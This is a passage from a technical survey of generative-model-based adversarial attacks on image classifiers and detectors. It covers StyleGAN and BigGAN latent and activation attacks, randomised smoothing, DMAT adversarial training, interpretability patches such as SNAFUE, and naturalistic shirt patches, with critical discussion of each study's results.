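Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 2,400 style-attack images and 2,400 noise-attack images from LSUN. Each set had 200 images for each of ten scenes and two objects. The majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style images and 99.7% of the noise images. By comparison, 9% to 16% of Song and colleagues' small generated images had failed a human check.

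Workers also judged whether each picture was real or generated. They took 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images for real, compared with 74.3% of the noise images and 70.8% of the style images. With 2,400 images of each kind, the 0.4-point gap for the noise images is well within chance. The 3.9-point gap for the style images is about three standard errors, so the style attack probably makes pictures look slightly less real. The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues don't give that score, so it is unclear how much less real the unaltered images look than photographs.

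Those are good results for an attack without an image-distance term, but they cover only LSUN, where an edit is least likely to change the correct label.

### A certificate that does not apply

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried their images on a certified defence, randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifying every noisy copy and returning the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. They prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a straight-line distance of

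R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A radius of 1.0 is small for a whole image. Cohen and colleagues point out that it allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, it allows a change of about two thirds of a level per value. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 gave correct and certified answers for 46% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and 0% at 2.0.

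The test used a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 on 400 style images and 400 noise images of cars and cats. The network's accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 21.7% on the style images and 37.8% on the noise images. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that unrestricted attacks can break the defence.

"Bypass" would be a better word, because this proof, like those that Song and colleagues' attack evaded, covers only small pixel changes. An edit that changes pixel values by a typical 5 levels moves a 224×224 image by 7.6, far beyond any radius this classifier can certify. Extending the guarantee to such edits would not be easy, because Cohen and colleagues also prove that the ball is the largest region that Gaussian smoothing can guarantee when only these probabilities are known. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays constant, not that it is correct, so the smoothed classifier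 could certify a wrong answer for the attacked image.

The accuracy figures probably understate what an attacker could do. An attack run against the smoothed classifier until it succeeded would leave accuracy near zero, so the images seem to have come from attacks on the ordinary classifier. If so, the test measures how well they transfer to the smoothed one. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 128 levels, which hides fine texture but leaves a changed pose or a missing object visible. That would help explain why the style images transferred better. Poursaeed and colleagues also don't say whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN images. If they were photographs, part of the drop may be due to the generator.

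### Training on the attack images

For training, they kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten rounds, because longer attacks tend to produce unrealistic images. They also used SPADE, a generator that draws a scene from a map of what each region should contain, to attack semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel.

| Task | Clean accuracy, before | After | Accuracy on attack images, before | After |
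|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Segmentation | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

The zeros follow from the method, since every attack runs until the classifier is wrong. The 78.4% is harder to interpret, because a new attack on the trained classifier, with no limit, could also continue until it succeeded. The figure presumably comes from images made beforehand or from a capped number of rounds, and it doesn't show that 78.4% of images would withstand a determined attacker.

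The gain on clean LSUN images is 0.6 points, or about 5% fewer errors. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute it to the realism of their images, arguing that StyleGAN's output stays close to the distribution of real photographs while PGD examples come from a different one. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) supports their point about PGD examples. It traces the clean accuracy lost in PGD training to the part of each perturbation that points away from the image manifold. Training on examples where this part is large can distort the decision boundary, and avoiding them preserves more clean accuracy.

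But that explains only why StyleGAN images might do no harm. The classifier also received many extra training images, and extra images often help whether or not they fool the classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues did not report the obvious control, which is to train on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, ran a similar control. Their method, AdvMix, inverts each training face into StyleGAN's layer codes. It keeps the coarse layers and replaces the fine ones, from 128×128 upward, with those of a random code. A gradient search then adjusts the fine layers until the classifier is wrong. A second method, RandMix, makes the same replacement without the search. The researchers trained classifiers for four CelebA attributes on images scaled to 64×64.

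| Training | Accuracy on "smiling" | Average over four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 87.07% |
| PGD, limit of 4 levels | 91.11% | 86.12% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 86.99% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 88.74% |

Random edits gave no benefit on average, while adversarial ones gave 1.7 points. Here the search for errors clearly mattered.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in the training set but not in the test set, and trained a linear classifier. When StyleGAN's training data contained red, green and blue digits equally often, RandMix scored 88.55% and AdvMix 85.07%. When 99.9% of the digits in that data were red, RandMix fell to 53.56% and AdvMix stayed at 85.00%. Random sampling works well if the generator often produces the variants the classifier needs to train on, and searching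 for them is worthwhile if it rarely does.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, training with random latent changes, which need no search, gave about four fifths of the accuracy gain from training with adversarial ones. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.2% accuracy for an ordinary classifier, 96.3% for one trained with random latent changes and 96.6% for one trained with adversarial latent changes. Extra synthetic data could therefore explain much of Poursaeed and colleagues' 0.6 points or almost none of it, and their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

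In a follow-up, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell even when they trained on weak pixel attacks, with a small limit and few rounds. So the gain in clean accuracy from training on StyleGAN attacks is not merely due to those attacks being weak. The follow-up adds that, in the StyleGAN training, the classifier saw equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the attack changed two neighbouring layers at a time to make the images more varied.

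The follow-up's main claim is that this training also protects against attacks it did not include. In the table, the spatial attack shifts pixels, the recolouring attack changes colours, and perceptual training uses adversarial images within a limited distance of the originals, as measured by a learned metric of visual similarity.

| LSUN classifier | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
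|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on StyleGAN attacks | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Trained on PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual training | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The published averages over unseen attacks are 42.1% for StyleGAN training, 36.5% for perceptual training and 13.0% for PGD training. These averages are not quite comparable, because each excludes the attack used in training, so those for perceptual and PGD training include the StyleGAN attack, on which both do badly. On the three attacks that neither StyleGAN nor perceptual training used, StyleGAN training averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. This lead is modest, and the stronger argument for StyleGAN training is that it keeps 17 more points of clean accuracy.

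### When the edit changes the correct answer

Gowal and colleagues changed only the fine layers because the coarse ones might determine the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reject this restriction. They write that coarse style changes "do not alter the label (e.g. gender)" and change only high-level aspects of the image.

In the earlier paper, however, Poursaeed and colleagues note that the attack on the gender classifier sometimes alters masculine or feminine features. In their pictures, some women's faces became more masculine, and a man lost his beard. A man without a beard is still a man, but a generated face doesn't belong to a real person whose gender someone could look up. The only possible standard is therefore whether people still see the same gender, and nobody checked this for the faces, because the human study covered only LSUN.

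LSUN is safer because a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms has learned to generate nothing else, so most edits still produce a bedroom even though StyleGAN takes no class label. A StyleGAN trained on faces generates men and women from the same latent space, so the search can cross from one to the other. Segmentation falls in between. SPADE receives the correct label of every region as its input, but the attack changes the scales and biases that SPADE computes from that input, so the image may no longer match the label map.

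Restricting the attack to fine layers doesn't always solve the problem. Fine layers control colour, so they are a poor choice for attacking a classifier of hair colour or make-up. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that one rarely knows which variations should affect a label. Some tasks have a suitable split of the layers, but the attacker has to justify the split for each task.

Any attack that stays on the image manifold may also work by adding real features of the wrong class, and the more it does so, the less certain it is that the original label is still correct. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with an added step that projects each update onto a local approximation of the manifold. These attacks had to move the image considerably further than attacks that left the manifold, and their changes were visually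 meaningful. For example, an attack that changed a classifier's answer from "plane" to "bird" added features of a bird.

### On-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built this condition into a definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Let p be the true distribution of images and labels. A changed version x′ of an image x with label y is an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier f gets it wrong, f(x′) ≠ y, but y is still the most probable label, p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′. An edit that really turns a 5 into a 6 does not qualify, because 5 is no longer the most probable label.

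Nobody knows p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on fives should produce fives, whichever latent code the search reaches. They also built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates. The latent code consists of the transformation's parameters, the font and the letter, so they did not have to learn a generator and the label cannot change.

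Their experiments separated two kinds of error that people often discuss together. Ordinary PGD examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, and projecting attacked letters back onto it nearly always recovered the original image. On-manifold examples behaved like ordinary test errors. Increasing the training set from 250 to 40,000 images lowered the test error and the success rate of latent attacks together, but hardly changed the success rate of PGD.

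Training on latent attacks should therefore raise clean accuracy, because it amounts to training on hard but legitimate images. The gain was large on the letters, where the manifold was exact, but smaller on handwritten characters, and it faded on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on faces. Stutz and colleagues attribute the decline to generators that matched the data less and less well, and they expected better generators to help. When they replaced the generator with adversarial shifts, rotations and shears, the gain on clothing returned and was larger than the gain from random transformations of the same kind.

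### On-Manifold ImageNet

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to test this idea on photographs with varied textures. StyleGAN can't reproduce such photographs exactly, so any result would mix the effect of the training with the effect of the inversion error. They removed the error by changing the dataset instead of the generator:

1. Take 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ImageNet, in ten broad classes of equal size.
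2. Train a StyleGAN on the training images.
3. For every image, find the w that minimises LPIPS plus the absolute pixel error.
4. Replace the photograph with its reconstruction g(w), and keep w and the label.

They call the result On-Manifold ImageNet. Every image in it has an exact code because StyleGAN generated the image from that code. The reconstruction may still differ from the photograph, but the experiment now uses the reconstruction as its starting image.

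The latent attack looks for a shift λ that maximises the classifier's loss on g(w + λ), with no entry of λ larger in magnitude than η = 0.02, where η is now a limit and not the noise variable above. It works like PGD but changes the latent code instead of the pixels. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, Lin and colleagues use a single StyleGAN for all ten classes, so only the small limit keeps the attack from changing the class of the image itself, for example from a dog to a cat.

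Lin and colleagues' training method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), adds the loss after a pixel attack to the loss after a latent attack for each image. The pixel attack has a limit of 4 levels out of 255, and both attacks take five steps during training. To test each trained ResNet-50, they ran new attacks with 50 steps.

| Training | Clean | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack | Clean, original photographs |
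|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 79.2% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% |
| Both (DMAT) | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% |

Each kind of training protects almost solely against its own attack, as Stutz and colleagues' distinction between the two would suggest. Latent training leaves the classifier defenceless against pixel noise, and pixel training adds only 7 points against the latent attack. Two years later, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) similarly concluded that standard adversarial training concentrates on directions off the manifold and neglects those along it.

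DMAT keeps most of both benefits and still gains 3.2 points on clean images. Its protection against latent attacks remains weak, as they make it misclassify about 74% of the images it had classified correctly. This is much worse than the 78.4% accuracy on attacked LSUN images, but the datasets and attacks differ, and a fresh attack with 50 steps is a much harder test.

Latent training with a one-step attack gave the highest clean accuracy, 2.7 points above training with the stronger five-step attack. If the gain came only from hard examples, one would expect the stronger attack to help more. Part of the gain may come from training on many slightly different versions of each image. Random latent shifts would also provide such versions, but Lin and colleagues did not test them.

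The last column matters most for practical use. The ordinary classifier loses 7.5 points when it moves from reconstructions to the original photographs, so the two differ in ways that affect classification. All four kinds of adversarial training reduce this loss, including training on pixel attacks. But every classifier in the table was trained on reconstructions. Without a comparison to a classifier trained on the 69,480 photographs themselves, we can't tell whether DMAT's 74.7% is better than ordinary training on real images would achieve.

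DMAT also did better than pixel training against attacks that were not used in training either model. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, accuracy was 31.8% with DMAT and 19.8% with pixel training. Under a pixel attack limited by straight-line distance, it was 51.4% and 42.0%. Latent training alone scored 22.4% and 5.9% on the two attacks, so DMAT beat both of the methods it combines. On the original photographs, its gains over pixel training were similar, at 13.0 points for fog and 8.7 for straight-line distance.

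### Later results

DMAT's advantage depended on having exact latent codes for the images. In 2021, Lau and colleagues, a group that included most of the DMAT team, applied it to ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which their GAN could only approximate. Clean accuracy, which DMAT had previously improved, was now lower than with pixel training alone (82.8% compared with 84.2%), as was accuracy under PGD (45.0% compared with 49.9%). DMAT still did better against several unseen attacks. To their surprise, Lau and colleagues attributed this to the inexact reconstructions.

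Their remedy was to replace the GAN with a normalising flow, a generator that is invertible by design. Every image then has an exact code, and the attack can change the code and the pixels of one image together:

x′ = G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ

Here G is the flow, λ is the latent change and δ is the pixel change. In a comparison of the two generators with everything else equal, the flow raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 82.8% and accuracy under PGD from 47.0% to 53.2%.

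This solves the inversion problem but changes what "on-manifold" means. An invertible generator needs as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values, and it can produce any image, including pure static, so its image manifold is the whole space of images. A latent attack through a flow, unlike one through StyleGAN's w, is therefore not confined to realistic pictures. It differs from PGD only in limiting changes to the flow's numbers instead of the pixels, and equal shifts in those numbers produce more natural changes than equal shifts of pixels. The better results may come more from the faithful starting images than from any manifold.

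Lau and colleagues' full method also blends pairs of training images before attacking them. On On-Manifold ImageNet, it reached 50.9% accuracy under the pixel attack and 23.9% under the latent attack, both higher than DMAT. Its clean accuracy was 73.7%, 4.2 points below DMAT and 1.0 below ordinary training. Without the pixel attack in training, the method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 96.9%. So the latent part of the method can improve clean accuracy, but training with a strong pixel attack as well can cancel that gain.

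Current methods for robust training mostly use generators differently. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, rely on adversarial training. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, supply synthetic data for this training. The paper also uses their internal representations as a training signal. The attacks in this approach still change pixels rather than the generator's inputs.

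Latent attacks are better suited to training detectors of AI-generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack that alters the starting noise of a diffusion model until the detector classifies the resulting image as real. Training on pixel attacks raised the detector's average accuracy above its baseline of 79.19% in every setting, but training on the latent attacks raised it substantially more. This task also avoids the difficulty with gender and beards, because the correct label stays the same however the attack changes the generated image.

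## Attacking BigGAN's internal activations to find what a classifier relies on

An attack that fools a classifier can also help its developers debug it. If adding a feature to a picture of a bee makes the classifier label it a fly, the classifier probably associates that feature with flies. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, where they developed a method to find features that people can describe in words and that fool the classifier on many images. People usually can't describe pixel noise in words, so developers learn little from it except that noise can fool the classifier.

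Like HRFA, the attack uses a frozen BigGAN, but instead of changing the input code as HRFA does, it mainly changes activations, the numbers that each BigGAN block passes to the next. Casper and colleagues also adjust the input slightly because this made the attacks work better.

### What the activations add

Each block in BigGAN outputs a stack of feature maps. The values in these maps, called activations, correspond to positions in the image, unlike the numbers in the input code. This lets an attacker change one corner of the image and leave most of the rest alone. There are also far more activations than numbers in the code, so changing them gives the attacker more freedom but less assurance that the image will look realistic, as with StyleGAN's styles.

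The choice of block also matters. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) compared changes at different depths of the 512×512 BigGAN-deep. They divided each activation's change by that activation's usual standard deviation to make the sizes comparable, and followed the gradient toward a randomly chosen wrong class. They initially limited the total size of the change to 1, then loosened the limit after every step until the classifier gave the wrong answer, so the final size indicates how much change the classifier withstands.

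| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained on pixel attacks (straight-line limit) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained on pixel attacks (limit per pixel value) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

BigGAN's early layers control coarse features and its late layers fine ones, as in StyleGAN. Compared with a ResNet50 trained without pixel attacks, one trained on them withstood changes 14 to 19 times as large in the last six layers, but only about a third as large in the first six. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a classifier to ignore fine texture and so depend more on coarse features, including unreliable ones.

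The sizes in the table are not the smallest possible. A search over all layers can make any change that a search over the middle six can, so its smallest possible change can't be larger. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the search needed changes of size 35 or 36 when it could alter all layers, and only 21 or 22 when it could alter just the middle six. As with longer latent codes, the extra freedom made smaller changes possible but harder to find. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons between columns.

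### Patches, regions and channels

Casper and colleagues tried four ways of putting an adversarial feature into a picture.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Limit | Where the feature appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | activations that draw a small, separate picture | 1/16 of the final image | pasted into a photograph at a random place |
| Region | a square area of one layer's activations, through all its feature maps | 1/8 of the layer | at a fixed place in a generated image |
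| Generalised patch | the same as for a region attack | 1/8 of the layer | cut out of the generated image and pasted into another |
| Channel | some of one layer's feature maps, over the whole picture | 1/4 of the layer | everywhere in a generated image, mostly as texture |

A generalised patch can have any shape. The program cuts one out by comparing the generated image before and after the region attack, smoothing the differences and keeping the 10% of pixels that changed most.

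Casper and colleagues wanted a universal attack, in which one feature changes the victim classifier's prediction on any starting image. Patch attacks worked best. Channel attacks easily fooled the classifier on single images but were hard to make universal, so the team settled for ones that work on any generated image of one class.

### A loss with a disguise

Write f for the victim, δ for the change to the activations and y for the wrong class the attacker wants. A(x, δ, t, l) is the attacked picture, made from starting image x with a random transformation t, such as blur or rotation, and the feature at location l. (Region attacks have no l, because the location is fixed.) The search looks for the δ that minimises the average, over many draws of x, t and l, of

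CE(f(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the victim gives y a high probability. Since the attacker doesn't choose x, t or l, a δ that only works on one photograph has a high average loss. The starting images also shape the feature. If every x is a bee, the search finds a feature that makes the victim classify bees as flies, and that feature may look quite different from a fly.

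Without further terms, though, the search could simply draw a fly. The second part of the loss, R, discourages this:

R(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · L_D(P(a)) + λ₃ · H(c(P(a))) − λ₄ · CE(c(P(a)), y)

Here P(a) is the feature on its own, cut out and resized, and c is a second classifier. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static. Every attack includes this term. The other three are optional and form the disguise:

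- L_D is low when BigGAN's discriminator takes the feature for a real picture. This attack thus finds a new use for a network that most attackers discard.
- H is the entropy of c's answer, which is low when c is confident in some class. The search is free to settle on any class.
- The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards features to which c gives little chance of being y.

The researchers used ResNet50 classifiers trained on pixel attacks for c, which made the features easier to describe. Song and colleagues set a stricter constraint, using their auxiliary classifier to keep the whole image in its original class, whereas here the feature may resemble anything except the target.

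### How well the patches work

Casper and colleagues compared the full method with six reduced versions to see which parts matter. Four each omit one part: the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term or the last disguise term. The fifth omits all three disguise terms, and the sixth omits those terms and the generator, which leaves an ordinary pixel patch. For each version, they made universal attacks with random target classes on an ordinary ResNet50 until they had 250 disguised attacks, and averaged each attack's result over 100 photographs.

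The pixel patches were the least effective at raising the victim's confidence in the target class. As a baseline, the researchers also pasted in real photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size. The victim's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024 with these, and 0.0018 with pieces cut from the centre of such photographs. The attack patches must therefore contain something that affects the classifier far more strongly than an ordinary example of the class.

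It is less certain that the patches are disguised. A patch counted as disguised if the victim network classified it, shown alone, as something other than the target. The test therefore relied on the same network whose mistakes were under study, and no panel of people checked the results. One patch meant to make ResNet50 answer "pufferfish" shows a crane, the bird, with a pufferfish's colours and pattern. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the patch may hide the crane's finer details and leave the pufferfish-like ones, in which case the classifier's answer is partly right. They add that people find such a resemblance more easily once they know the target. A fair human test would therefore show the patch at its final size and not reveal the target.

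To test the attack physically, the researchers made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest average confidence, and photographed each beside each of nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, the classifier's confidence in the target class averaged 0.312, more than half of the average before printing, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Since confidence can't fall below zero, a spread this wide means that some photographs fooled the classifier strongly while many hardly affected it. The ten patches were also the best of 100, so a typical patch would probably do worse.

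The patches sometimes worked without access to the victim network. Casper and colleagues trained them against seven other networks at once, then tested them on ResNet50. Many failed, though a sizeable share raised ResNet50's confidence in the target class above 0.1. Two of the seven networks were ResNet50s trained on pixel attacks, so the patches had been trained against the victim's architecture.

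Training on these attacks appears to help against them. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as alligator and crocodile, the researchers used 1,024 images, half of them attacked, to retrain the network to tell the two apart. Accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points (60 for patches, 33 for channel attacks and 32 for region attacks). The largest gain was 69 points, so accuracy before that training was at most 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The gains were therefore probably measured on attacked images alone. Like Poursaeed and colleagues' results, they don't show how well the retrained network would resist new attacks.

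### Natural-looking patches from the input code

Patches can also come from the input code alone. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, wanted a shirt print that hides its wearer from a person detector without looking suspicious. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each a confidence. The search starts from a random code z and minimises

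L = L_det + 0.1 · TV

For each box, L_det multiplies the confidence that the box contains an object by the confidence that the object is a person. It takes the highest product in each image and averages these over a batch. The program pastes the patch onto the clothes of everyone in the image, so the patch has to work on people of different sizes.

The attack used the original BigGAN at 128×128, with 120 numbers in z and the class set to "dog". The table gives average precision on a standard set of street photographs. A score of 100% means the detector finds the same people as it does without a patch, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

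| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 69.6% | 59.7% | 65.4% |
| BigGAN dog, made against the same detector | 12.1% | 8.7% | 42.5% |
| Earlier pixel patch, made against a YOLO detector | 2.1% | 3.3% | 39.4% |

A white square already hides many people from the detectors, so an attack's effect is only the difference from that row. The BigGAN patches still have a large effect, but the pixel patch beats them on all three detectors, although its makers optimised it against only one. The BigGAN patches are weaker because the search is limited to 120 numbers and has to produce a realistic dog.

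In return, people found the patches more natural. In a survey of 24 people, 67% and 75% called two BigGAN patches natural, against 8% and 50% for two pixel patches. In a second group of 24, 62.5% called another BigGAN patch natural, and 100% said the same of a real photograph of a dog. When the dog patch was printed on a shirt, YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% to 44% of video frames, depending on the place, down from 100%.

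To preserve realism, Hu and colleagues keep every number in the code within τ of zero. Their default τ is 50 times the standard deviation used in BigGAN's training, so it hardly restricts the code. Smaller values of τ do matter. In a comparison of five patches, realism declined as the code's largest number and the attack's strength increased.

A StyleGAN2 trained on anime faces, with 512 numbers in z, gave weaker attacks than the BigGAN dog. Its patches scored 34% to 40% on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with 8.7% for the dog, where lower is stronger. The longer code didn't help, though the subject and resolution changed too. BigGAN's peacock patch also only got down to 25%, so the subject of the image can matter as much as the length of the code.

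The small code may also limit how robust a patch can be. When Hu and colleagues trained under all their transformations at once, including rotation, shifts, blur and creases, precision under the same transformations was 60%, about what a white square achieves without them. They suspect that the latent space contains no patch that works under all the transformations. Casper and colleagues also trained their patches under blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, but they could alter BigGAN's activations. This comparison supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the attacked models and transformations differ. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, a follow-up that shares an author with Hu's paper, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) say that earlier methods needed a lot of tuning to make patches both natural and effective.

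### The bee, the traffic light and the fly

A shirt patch only has to fool a network, but a debugging tool also has to show why the network failed. An effective patch doesn't establish the reason, because it may work through the objects that people see in it or through a faint pattern that they miss. Casper and colleagues therefore used the patches only to generate hypotheses, which they tested with ordinary photographs.

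Their best-known example went as follows:

1. They optimised features to make ResNet50 classify any picture of a bee as a fly.
2. They looked at the results and noticed coloured circles.
3. They guessed that the network treats a bee together with colourful balls as a fly.
4. They looked for a real object with this appearance and chose a traffic light.
5. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee.

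Pasting the traffic light into the picture changed ResNet50's classification from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence. The traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, so no optimiser could have hidden a pattern in it. The test could have disproved the prediction, so its result is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the patch.

For these experiments, they left out the disguise terms, so the test supports the basic attack but provides little evidence about the value of the disguise. They did the same with images of Indian elephants, which the network classified as African elephants after a blue object was pasted in.

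The attack is also useful because the feature it finds depends on the starting class. For comparison, the researchers generated pictures that make ResNet50 as confident as possible in "fly" without starting from a bee. These contained little that resembled a traffic light, and pictures generated the same way for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian elephants. Someone who saw only the fly pictures would probably not have thought of traffic lights.

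These results don't show how common such failures are. People picked the motif and the object, and allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for most attacks. The published examples are the six photographs out of 50 in which the paste raised the target confidence most, and the averages cover only those six. The explanation is also weaker without a control that pastes in random objects of the same size. Bees and flies look alike, and any object that covers part of a bee might push the classifier toward "fly", so the control would show how much the coloured lights contribute.

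Casper and colleagues also tried the reverse, pasting bees into pictures of traffic lights to make the classifier label them "fly", but did not claim that the results were adversarial. A year later, Casper and two colleagues wrote that these examples had failed to cause the intended mistake.

### Automating the paste test

That later paper, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), replaced the human search with a program called SNAFUE. For each pair of source and target classes, SNAFUE makes ten adversarial patches through BigGAN's activations. It then runs these patches and 265,457 natural images through the victim network and compares their activations in the second-to-last layer. It selects the 300 natural images most similar to any adversarial patch, then drops those the victim might take for the target class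 (any with the target among its top ten predictions). Finally, it pastes each remaining candidate into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten candidates that most raise the victim's confidence in the target.

SNAFUE's developers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including one that changes the label from "bee" to "fly", and SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases, the patches had features similar to those that people had found. SNAFUE also produced many new examples. Pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network classify the image as "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle made it classify the image as "tricycle". The developers attribute these two errors to biases in the training photographs.

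They also ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the victim often confuses. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% changed the victim's answer to the target class in at least half the trials. For control patches cut from real photographs of the target class and screened at the same rate, the figure was 10.4%. The selected patches therefore worked about two thirds as often as the controls, even though the search had excluded images that looked like the target to the victim.

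SNAFUE mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried 100 pairs of clothing and traffic objects, because vision systems in vehicles must not miss pedestrians. The generated patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. If a generated patch worked because of content that people can describe, natural images with similar content should come closer to matching its effect. Either SNAFUE picks poor matches, or much of a generated patch's effect comes from details that a description leaves out. A description of a patch for unrelated classes is therefore only a guess about why the patch works until a paste test confirms it.

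### Finding faults that researchers planted

Researchers can't tell how many faults a tool has missed in an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows all the faults it has. They can get around this by planting faults themselves. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on selected photographs to make them tell two classes apart by the wrong feature. One network learned from palaces under clear skies and castles under cloudy ones. The researchers then changed activations in the first six layers of BigGAN until the network confused the two classes, and counted how often the planted feature visibly changed in the expected direction. They ran 100 tests in each direction for every pair of classes.

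| Class A and its planted feature | Class B and its planted feature | Fault visible, A to B | Fault visible, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, in snow | Husky, on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on the right | Cup, handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
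| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

Colour and background show up much more reliably than the side of a handle. The last row shows how the results depend on the generator. BigGAN easily removes leaves from oranges, but Dunn and colleagues think it rarely draws lemons with leaves, so the same fault is hard to see by adding leaves to lemons. In their 2020 study, people rejected about 53 of every 192 unaltered BigGAN images because they didn't show the intended class. Casper and colleagues also list generator quality as a basic limit on their method.

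The percentages need a baseline, because a palace might gain clouds as it becomes a castle even if the network has no planted fault. Castles and cloudy skies may go together in BigGAN's training data too. The researchers also judged the images themselves, knowing what they had planted. They did run the same pairs on an unaltered EfficientNet-B4 and found at least 200 failures for each pair, but these fitted no simple description, such as reliance on the sky. They argue that there is no reason to expect a classifier to rely on features that people have names for. If that is generally true, the bee and the traffic light are among the minority of faults that are easy to describe, and a tool that looks for describable features will miss the rest.

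### Later comparisons with other tools

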